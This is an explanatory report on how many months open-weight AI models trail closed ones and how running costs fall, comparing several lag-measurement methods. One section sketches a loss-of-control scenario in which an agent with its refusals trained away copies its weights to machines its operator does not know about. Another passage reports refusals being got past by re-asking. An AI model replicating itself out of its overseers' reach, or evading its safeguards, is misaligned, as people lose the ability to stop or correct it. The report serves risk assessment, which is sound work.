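# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones, and how fast they become cheap to run

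## Open weights, lag and running cost

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and let customers use the model only over the internet. Since 2023 the most capable models have nearly always been closed, and open-weight models have matched their test scores some months later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the delay at less than a year. Running a model of a given ability has also become much cheaper each year. Together, these trends affect how soon a person or small group with a modest budget can use an ability that first appeared at a large AI company, with no developer watching them.

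The lag and the running cost both depend a good deal on how one defines them, and researchers who seem to disagree about either have often measured different things.

### Weights, tokens and benchmarks

A language model is a very large calculation that predicts what comes next in a text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion of them. Training is the expensive part. Afterwards, the weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable hardware can run the model. The model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that run models for customers charge by the token.

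Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, which others need to reproduce the work. Few releases go that far. None of the sixteen notable releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction hardly affects who can run a model, since running or altering it takes only the weights. Some licences forbid commercial use, but this restrains only people who intend to comply.

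A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported GPQA Diamond scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 73.3% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). A combined index merges results from many benchmarks into one score, so that a model's standing does not depend on a single test. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the company Artificial Analysis publishes other indexes. Points on one index do not convert to points on another at a fixed rate.

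### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model controls access to it and can log requests, screen them with classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous content), ban accounts, and repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it. The developer can also withdraw the model, as OpenAI did when it retired o1-preview from its API, the interface through which other people's software calls a model.

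Developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this loss as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, because people can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT License, which lets anyone redistribute and modify the weights (DeepSeek, 2025). If DeepSeek took down its download page, every existing copy would still work.

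Safeguards that a developer trains into the weights do stay with the model when someone downloads it, but further training can remove them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a late round of training meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, and most developers do something similar to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. AISI considers this refusal training often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Sometimes retraining isn't even necessary. When DeepSeek's later V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

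AISI also lists benefits of this permanence. A hospital or laboratory can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, and can count on it not changing or disappearing. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. These benefits and the risk both come from users having their own copies of the weights. A developer cannot recall those copies if the model turns out to be dangerous, so it has to decide what to do about any dangerous ability before release.

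### Lag

For an open-weight model released on day *t* with score *s*,

lag = *t* − *T*(*s*)

where *T*(*s*) is the first day on which any publicly available closed model scored *s* or more. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this rule to major open-weight releases since May 2024, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Raschka gives it a lag of 130 days, which is the time since OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, pairs the same two models on several benchmarks and finds the same lag, about 4.3 months.

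However, the estimated lag depends on the measure used, as R1 shows. On the ECI, R1 scores 139.9 and o1-preview 136.0, so o1-preview no longer counts as having reached R1's level. The first closed model that does is the finished o1, which scores 142.8 and which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024. The same formula then gives R1 a lag of 34 days. DeepSeek's announcement also supports the shorter figure, since it put R1 on a par with o1.

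The two numbers can differ without either being a mistake, because the closed frontier (the best closed models publicly available at a given date) rises in steps as developers release record-setting models every few months. A small difference in score can therefore match an open model to an earlier closed one and lengthen its lag by the whole gap between two releases. Had R1 scored four points lower on the ECI, its lag would have been 130 days there as well. Four points is well within the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's interval for o1-preview, 132.9 to 143.1, includes R1's score. The lag of any single model is therefore a rough figure, and averages over many models or many benchmarks are more reliable.

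The formula gives the lag at release. After that, the lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became public on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's rule. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Other things being equal, a figure that averages over every day of a period, as Epoch AI's does, will therefore be higher than one that uses only release days.

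Lag also differs from the score gap, which is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 at 51 points on another Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had reached 60 by then, so the lag was 3.4 months and the score gap was nine points. The size of the score gap depends on both the lag and how fast closed models improve. If closed models gain two points a month, a four-month lag means a gap of eight points. If they speed up to three points a month, the gap grows to twelve even though the lag is still four months. A widening score gap is therefore weak evidence that the lag is growing.

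All these dates are when models became publicly available. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. The lag behind the leading companies' internal models is longer by an unknown amount.

### Looking backward and looking forward

A measured lag of four months today would not imply that today's best closed model will have an open-weight equal in four months.

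The formula gives a backward-looking measure, the age of the ability that is open now. People who plan defences mostly want a forward-looking one, the time until today's best closed ability is open. The LessWrong analysis explains the difference by imagining a clock for each of a series of benchmark scores, usually five percentage points apart. The clock starts when the first closed model passes the score and stops when the first open-weight model does. Assigning the resulting gap to the closed model's date gives the forward-looking measure, and assigning it to the open-weight model's date gives the backward-looking one.

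The forward-looking measure can underestimate the lag for recent closed models, because open-weight models have yet to pass many of the marks those models passed. Suppose closed models passed ten marks in January, and by December open-weight models had passed six of them, after five months on average. The other four gaps have reached eleven months, and nobody knows when they will close. Averaging only the six finished gaps gives a lag of five months for January, which is certainly too low, since the average would be 7.4 months even if open-weight models passed the other four marks immediately. The bias is worst for the most recent models, which are the ones people care about.

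The backward-looking measure avoids this by counting each gap on the day it closes. It leaves out gaps that are still open, for past months just as for the current one, which keeps the figures comparable over time. But it therefore gives no information about abilities that no open-weight model has yet matched, and those may well be the dangerous ones.

This way of measuring the lag also produces some odd-looking data points. A reader of the LessWrong analysis asked why Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, appeared ten months behind on one benchmark when its score suggested a smaller lag. The reply was that the ten months measured the gap the model had closed. When an open-weight model passes several closed models' scores at once, some of those scores may have gone unmatched for a long time, even if the highest one is recent.

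Using the past lag as a forecast means assuming that future gaps will last about as long. AISI, which treats the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare, declines to assume this. Two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute had recorded, and it said that its measured lag did not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat them. Trend lines have also been poor predictors of the lag. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line of best fit through one index until the lag reached zero on the date in its title, but warned that a single index might mislead. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

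### What it costs to run a model

The most visible cost is the list price, the provider's charge per million tokens. Input, the text a model reads, is priced separately from output, the text it writes. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, with a discount to $0.14 for input that its servers had recently processed and stored. A job with two million new input tokens and half a million output tokens would have cost about $2.20, split almost evenly between input and output.

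List prices alone are not very informative. A cheap model may cost more than an expensive one if it needs four times as many tokens to finish a job, or if it fails three times out of four. A more useful measure is running cost, the total an operator pays to have a model do a task or to keep it working for a month. Operators of closed models have to pay whatever the developer or its partners charge, while operators of open-weight models can choose between the developer's own service, other companies that host the same weights, rented hardware and their own hardware.

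Tracking prices over time requires holding ability fixed. The constant-ability price is the lowest price, at a given date, of any model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. It falls when a provider cuts its prices or when a new, cheaper model reaches the score. With closed models alone it could rise again, since a developer can raise prices or retire a model. Published weights put a ceiling on it, because anyone can keep running them for the cost of hardware and electricity. According to the LessWrong analysis, bugs in how some outside companies run open-weight models can slightly lower quality. The lowest advertised price may then buy slightly less ability than the benchmark score implies.

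Finally, a small operator is a person or group that can spend up to about $20,000 a month on computing. That is roughly the rent for one server with eight GPUs, the processors that run AI models, or about $27 an hour around the clock. At DeepSeek's launch price, the same money would have bought about nine billion tokens of R1's output. The $20,000 limit is a convention that includes a start-up, a criminal gang or a well-paid individual, and excludes states and large companies.

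### How a small operator could lose control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. It could begin with a small operator who downloads a capable model, trains away its refusals and runs it as an agent, in a loop where it can execute commands, use the web and spend money. The operator may intend harm, or may only want income and not look closely at how the agent earns it. The agent might then copy the weights and its instructions to machines the operator does not know about, perhaps because more copies get more done. Switching off the first server would leave those copies running. The developer of a closed model could still cut off access for every copy at once, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model.

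Four abilities matter most here. Replication is the ability to obtain money and computers and set up a working copy without help. Long unsupervised work keeps such a copy going. Researchers often express this ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Hacking would give an agent machines it has not paid for, and testers measure it in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack. AI research would let the agent improve its successors. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks hacking and autonomous work among other capabilities.

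There are reasons to doubt the story would get far. It requires one model to have several of these abilities, and every copy needs hardware large enough to run it. Whoever pays for that hardware may notice. Governments and companies will also have had equally capable closed models for the length of the lag, and far more computing power to run them. How much protection that gives depends on what they do with the time, and on whether the small operator's costs fall fast enough to support many copies instead of one.

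## Lag measured on combined benchmark indices

Computing a lag requires a score that is available for both an open-weight model and the closed models before it. A single benchmark rarely provides one for long, because models released two years apart have often been tested on different benchmarks, and the ones they share tend to be too easy for the newer model or too hard for the older one. Some combined indices avoid this problem by estimating each model's general ability from whatever tests it was given. Epoch AI and Raschka both base their lag estimates on such indices.

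### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a simple version of it to AI models, and the ECI uses their approach. For a given model and benchmark, they assume that

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

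Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy benchmark has difficulty 130, a hard one has difficulty 150, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model with ability 150 should then score 98% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. So if one model took only the easy test and scored 98%, and another took only the hard test and scored 50%, they have about the same ability. The estimate from the easy test is much less reliable, because one more percentage point on that test would raise the model's estimated ability by about 3.5 points, compared with only 0.2 on the hard test.

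Ho and colleagues inferred the benchmarks' difficulties from models tested on more than one benchmark. They estimated every ability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that brought predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and dropped models with three or fewer results. Epoch AI also requires at least four results per model for the public index. Some of the results come from Epoch AI's own tests, and others come from independent leaderboards or from developers, who may report only flattering ones.

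The equation fixes abilities only relative to one another. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore set the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A score means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. On that conversion, a model eight points behind another could handle tasks about a third as long.

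Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, and chose one for simplicity. In their data, Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. So the lag in general ability may differ a lot from the lag in a particular ability. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index in October 2026.

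Since all the data go into one fit, new results for some models can shift the scores of others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. The shifts are usually small, but even a small one can change a lag a lot. In Epoch AI's table of October 2025, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1, just under GPT-4o's 128.4. In the table of May 2026, it scored 129.1, just over GPT-4o's 128.9. Although the models themselves had not changed, Llama's match moved from GPT-4o, which was 71 days older, to the next closed model up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 33 days older. Its lag therefore fell from 71 days to 33.

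### Three months, four months or six

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch AI plotted the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time, then averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines to get the lag and the vertical distance to get the score gap.

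The average covers lags of very different lengths. DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model released in May 2024, matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. The gap closed a few months later, when Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. The score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This time, for each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they drew many random resamples of their benchmark results and refitted the whole index on each. They counted the open-weight model as having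 caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resamples.

That test is lenient because an open-weight model can score below a closed one in 94 of 100 resamples and still count as its equal. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The six-month figure also fits the eight-point score gap better. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, closed developers need about seven months to gain that much. Six months is therefore probably the better estimate of how long an open-weight model takes to really match a closed one. Four months is the more cautious figure for someone preparing defences, because it allows for the chance that an open-weight model is better than its measured score.

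Epoch AI describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger than the one it found in October. I would not read much into a change this small.

These two estimates alone are weak evidence that the lag grew. The newer estimate of four months lies well inside the earlier estimate's interval, the method changed between the two, and the newer average covers only five months, compared with almost three years for the earlier one.

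### Kimi K2.6 against Gemini 3 Pro

A single case shows how much the date of a match can move. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, had the highest open-weight score in Epoch AI's May table. These are its score and those of the closed models nearest to it:

| Model | Released | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 146.9–157.7 |
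| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.7 | 147.0–156.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 150.9–161.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Among closed models with a score, Gemini 3 Pro was the first to reach 151.6. The closest earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, fell 1.4 points short. The lag behind Gemini 3 Pro is therefore 153 days, or five months.

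If Kimi K2.6's true score were at the bottom of its interval, 148.4, GPT-5 would be the first closed model to have reached it, and the lag would be 256 days. If the true score were at the top, 159.3, Kimi K2.6 would have beaten every closed model then in the table, and there would be no lag.

That range overstates the uncertainty, because the models share much of it. All six intervals in the table extend much further above the score than below it, which suggests that resamples that raise one model's score tend to raise the others. Epoch AI compares two models within the same resample, which removes the shared part, so even small differences can be quite reliable. In November 2026, under the new method, GPT-6 Astra scored three points higher than Claude Fable 5.1, and Bogaart and colleagues gave a 99% probability that Astra was more capable.

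Kimi K2.6 is harder to place because it scores 1.6 points above GPT-5 and 1.9 below Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's 5% rule could also shorten its lag, to 130 days if it passed that test against GPT-5.2, which scored only a fraction of a point more than Gemini 3 Pro. Five months is the best single estimate, but anything from four to eight months is defensible.

The closed model Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has since scored 174, five points above the previous record. That is 22 points above Kimi K2.6's 151.6, but K2.6 dates from April, and Moonshot has released two stronger models since. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer Zvi mentions a preliminary, unofficial ECI score for the first of them, Kimi K3, that lies exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. This is weak evidence that K3 did not change the lag much.

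### Raschka's estimate on the Progress Index

Raschka's estimate runs to December 2026, so it covers the newer models. It uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, this index, like the ECI, uses item response theory, which the company applies to its own evaluations. One point on the index represents a much smaller difference in capability than one ECI point. On 3 December, Raschka gives scores of 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon had published two days earlier.

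Kimi K3.1 Pro's closed match is Claude Fable 5.1, so the lag was 93 days on 3 December. Ergo's match is the older Claude Fable 5, so Ergo was 175 days behind at release and 177 on 3 December. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. These are selected flagship releases, and their lags show no clear trend.

Raschka requires a closed model to have matched or exceeded the open-weight score, so the 93 days are more comparable with Epoch AI's six-month figure than with its four-month one. The December figure describes one model on one day, a month after that model's release, and uses a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the lag halved between spring and December.

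Combining the two indices gives a rough guess at the current score gap. By Raschka's rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored no higher than Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 an ECI of 166. If the same order holds on the ECI, Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least eight points behind Fable 5.2, about as far behind as open-weight models were in the spring. The order may not hold, since two models can easily rank differently on the two indices.

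### Chinese and American open-weight models

Raschka concludes that the best Chinese and American open-weight models are about three months apart. This figure is 177 days minus 93, which is the time between the releases of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. A more direct measure is how long Ergo trailed the first Chinese open-weight model to reach its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed that score by 4 November, 27 days before Ergo came out, so the lag by this measure is at least 27 days, and longer if another Chinese model reached the score earlier.

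American open-weight models looked much weaker in the spring. The best one with a score in Epoch AI's May table was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, at 140.8, which is 11 points below Kimi K2.6. The first closed model to reach gpt-oss-120b's level was o1, in December 2024, so by late May 2026 the best scored American model was 17 months behind the closed frontier, compared with six months for Kimi K2.6. The true difference may have been smaller, because the table lists a newer American model, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, without a score.

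A small operator can download models from either country, so the capability it can get today depends only on the best one. The gap between the two countries' open models would matter if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, but further progress would depend largely on American developers, whose open models are currently weaker.

### Why Raschka avoided the Intelligence Index

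Artificial Analysis is better known for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on a set of tests. Raschka avoided it because the tests change between versions. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests for version 4.1.1, including GPQA Diamond and the coding test SciCode. Version 5.0 also has nine, grouped into four equally weighted categories.

An index that averages test scores can change when its tests change. On version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks, according to Raschka, for an average of 26. Without the science category, the same model would score 30. Scores from different versions therefore cannot be compared, which makes it harder to measure a lag, because the open-weight model and the closed model it matches may be many months apart and often scored on different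 versions. An index that estimates the difficulty of each test handles such changes much better, because easier tests do not by themselves raise a model's estimated ability.

### Models without scores

Neither index covers models that closed companies have not released, which Epoch AI gives as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too low. Among public models, smaller ones have less complete results because Epoch AI tests frontier models first, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

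The measured lag may be too short if a closed model has no score, or too long if an open-weight model has none. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a closed model from August 2025, is in the May table without a score. If it had scored above 151.6, Kimi K2.6's lag would have been almost nine months instead of five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released four days after Kimi K2.6, also has no score there.

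The second kind of error has probably happened. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the gap looked larger than it was because several new open-weight models had too few results. It expected gpt-oss-120b, for example, to beat DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. In the later table, gpt-oss-120b is slightly below the R1 update, but a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 is 3.6 points above the update. Including the Qwen model reduces the lag on its release date from 220 days to 100, because the R1 update would otherwise have been the best open-weight model.

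Epoch AI cites some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do, which would make the true lag longer than either index shows.

A wider score gap on the ECI does not necessarily mean a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year. The frontier has more recently improved by 14 points a year, and at that pace the same lag produces more than twice the gap. A single release can also widen the gap without adding much to the lag. When Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, all open-weight models fell five points further behind the best closed model, but their lag grew by only one day.

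## Lag on individual benchmarks and the trend since 2023

If open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, the lag should be longer on tests whose questions they cannot see. *How far behind are open models*, the threshold study on LessWrong, is a direct attempt to check this, using nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Ihle (2026), who runs one of the benchmarks, announced the study in late May 2026. Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, so they may end up in a model's training data, on purpose or by accident. The owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret and runs the models on them.

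The study found a lag about twice as long on the private benchmarks. It also found that the lag had been growing since early 2025. Three months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. Most of that disagreement arises because the analyses used different tests and chose different models to mark the start and end of each lag.

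### How the threshold study works

For each mark on a benchmark, the study measures how many months passed between the first closed model to exceed it and the first open-weight model to do so. If the same two models were first at several marks on one benchmark, the study counts the pair only once.

The main difficulty is that no benchmark covers every model. If an open-weight model would have passed a mark in March but was never tested, and the next one to pass it did so in June, the measured lag is three months too long. The authors had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge for each mark whether an untested model would probably have changed the result much, and discarded the marks where it would have. They overruled some of these judgements, always to keep a mark that Opus had rejected. About 110 results remained, or six to seven per benchmark.

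The study's figures should be somewhat higher than lags computed one release at a time, even on identical data, because one release can close several old gaps at once. In an example from an exchange under the post, if DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, it would have reached the scores of closed models such as Gemini 3 Pro five months after they did, and the lower scores of Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro eight or nine months after. The study would include both lags in its average, whereas Raschka's rule would give only the five months.

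As of May 2026, the study put the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since. The lag for Chinese open-weight models alone has differed little from the overall lag since July 2024, but before then it was notably longer, because Meta's Llama models had been the ones keeping up.

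### Why private benchmarks show a longer lag

The authors suspect that open-weight developers fail to filter benchmark questions out of their training data, train towards the tests, or both. Memorising leaked questions doesn't help a model answer new questions of the same kind, whereas training on thousands of similar tasks does, though it may not help with anything else. Closed developers can do the same things, so the benchmark lag shrinks only to the extent that open-weight developers do them more.

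The study can't establish that this happened, because its public and private benchmarks also test different skills. The public set includes school mathematics, multiple-choice exams and coding exercises. The private set includes research mathematics (FrontierMath), unusual machine-learning problems (WeirdML) and tests of very long inputs. Open-weight models may be worse at unfamiliar problems even when the questions are public. The study also grouped the benchmarks by subject and found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private.

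Some of the difference may also come from how people run the tests. The owner of a private benchmark has good reason not to send the questions to a Chinese developer's servers. Ihle, Epoch AI and METR therefore run these models through other hosting companies, which sometimes introduce bugs that lower the scores. Comparing several hosts often reveals these bugs but can miss subtle ones. Any loss of quality makes open-weight models reach a given score late, or not at all.

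Closed developers may also have had an advantage on some of the private tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, has to send its questions to closed developers' servers to test their models. If either kind of access raised closed models' scores, the study starts measuring the lag too early and overstates it. The study includes two versions each of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, so this could affect four of the eight private benchmarks.

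The number of models tested also affects the measured lag. Scores depend partly on luck, and the first model to reach a given score tends to be a lucky one. If a benchmark tests twenty closed models near that score and only five open-weight ones, the early lucky result is more likely to come from a closed model. Most of the benchmarks do test more closed models. But this bias affects public benchmarks too, so it explains the longer lag on private benchmarks only if those have a higher ratio of closed to open-weight models.

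Public benchmarks have the opposite problem, because developers report many of the scores themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, every open-weight model that was first past a mark did so with a self-reported score. If such scores were inflated, the public lag would look shorter even if no model had been trained towards the test. Even honest testers can disagree by more than one mark. A reader pointed out that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, while the official result was about 69%.

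The paper counts six of the 17 benchmarks as cleanly and comparably run, three public and three private. The private ones are WeirdML, the trick-question test SimpleBench and METR's time horizons. Even these may give different lags. Open-weight models are very far behind on WeirdML, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, while Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found a lag of only 4.4 months.

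Results from outside the study are similarly mixed. FutureSearch reports that CAISI put DeepSeek-V4-Pro eight months behind on a set of less public benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test that few developers are likely to have trained for, during a period when scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. The test gives AI models the manual for a piece of IKEA furniture and a photo of its labelled parts, and asks in which step each part first appears. It is small, with 60 photos from three builds, and it depends on vision, which may be a particular weakness of some open-weight models.

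The best counterexample comes from the testing company Vals AI, which used the same private data and software for every model. According to the company Gradient, Kimi K3 scored 74.7% on the Vals Index in mid-2026, against 75.1% for the leader, Claude Fable 5. On Vals' test of extracting answers from 200-page credit agreements, the two models scored 71.6% and 71.8%, respectively.

If leaked questions were the main explanation, Kimi K3 should have done worse on Vals' private data. The near tie fits better with developers training on particular kinds of task. Companies want models that can read financial documents and fix code, so developers train on such work whether or not they have seen a particular test. They have much less reason to train on furniture photos or novel puzzles. This evidence is only suggestive, because Kimi K3 is newer than any model in the threshold study and some of the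 difference must be ordinary progress.

Most of these biases do not explain the rise since January 2025. A constant bias would lift the whole curve without changing its slope, and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath cannot affect the public benchmarks. The authors are somewhat reassured by seeing the same trend in two sets that share no benchmarks. However, this agreement is weaker support than it appears, because both sets test the same models, and one unusually quick release in January 2025 would put a minimum in both curves.

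### SemiAnalysis and the three eras

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because developers master each benchmark within a few years. They therefore divided the period into three eras, with different tests for each, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of the era. They ran most of the tests themselves, with the software, hardware and settings that people would have used when each open-weight model came out. They rescaled the results so that the best in each era was 100, and averaged them across benchmarks with equal weights.

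In the first era, early scaling, the benchmarks tested school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and multiple-choice knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, scored 75.7, while Llama 2 70B, Meta's open-weight model of mid-2023, scored 39.9. Open-weight models closed this gap in July 2024, almost 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86.

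Reasoning models began with o1-preview in September 2024, and the benchmarks used to test them included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. R1 came out four months later but was still 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

The tests for the agentic era covered software engineering, command-line work, web research and banking tasks. Cloutier and colleagues start this era with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months, with a score of 56.3. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a few weeks after Opus 4.5, did better than Opus 4.5 on these tests. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months, with a score of 72.4.

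The catch-up time nearly halved at each step, from 17 months to 8.5 and then 4.8. But the trend has only three points, and the first and last are questionable. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points, which suggests that a weaker open-weight model could have matched it earlier, and the analysis included only selected models. For the last point, Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 as the starting model because experts considered it the first reliable agent, even though GPT-5.2 scored higher. Starting from GPT-5.2 makes the last catch-up time six months, a drop of less than a third from 8.5.

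Closed developers also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues put the average time between leading closed releases at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. The lag, counted in closed releases instead of months, was about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third (or 3.6 for GPT-5.2). So open-weight developers matched a given model sooner in the third era than in the first, but closed companies released at least as many newer models in the meantime.

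Closed companies may now spend longer on safety testing, which would delay their releases and make open-weight developers look faster. Cloutier and colleagues argue that such delays are not new. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. For Anthropic's Mythos, they estimate 114 days between the end of training and the release of Fable 5.

### Why one trend rises and the other falls

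The two analyses disagree most about R1. Both measure a lag from the release of o1-preview. The threshold study ends it at R1, 4.3 months later, on each benchmark where R1 passed the same thresholds. SemiAnalysis ends it at R1's May update, after 8.5 months, because the original R1 fell short on its tests. Replacing 8.5 with 4.3 in the SemiAnalysis series gives lags of 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months. The lag then falls steeply until early 2025 and rises slightly afterward, which is roughly what the threshold study found.

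It is unclear whether R1 had caught up. It scored above o1-preview on the ECI, but within the margin of error. An earlier LessWrong post on WeirdML, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but says it did not quite catch up. R1 probably matched o1-preview on some kinds of problem but not others, in which case neither benchmark's estimate of the lag is wrong.

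The choice of subjects also contributes to the difference between the two trends. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026), the Doubleword article whose trend line reached zero in December 2026, also repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis. In coding, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures it had grown moderately, and the average stayed flat at just under five months. SemiAnalysis changed its tests from era to era, and its newest set is weighted heavily towards programming and computer use. A series that moves towards coding over time will show a falling lag even if the lag in most other subjects is rising. The threshold study has the opposite weighting, with puzzles and hard mathematics making up much of its private set.

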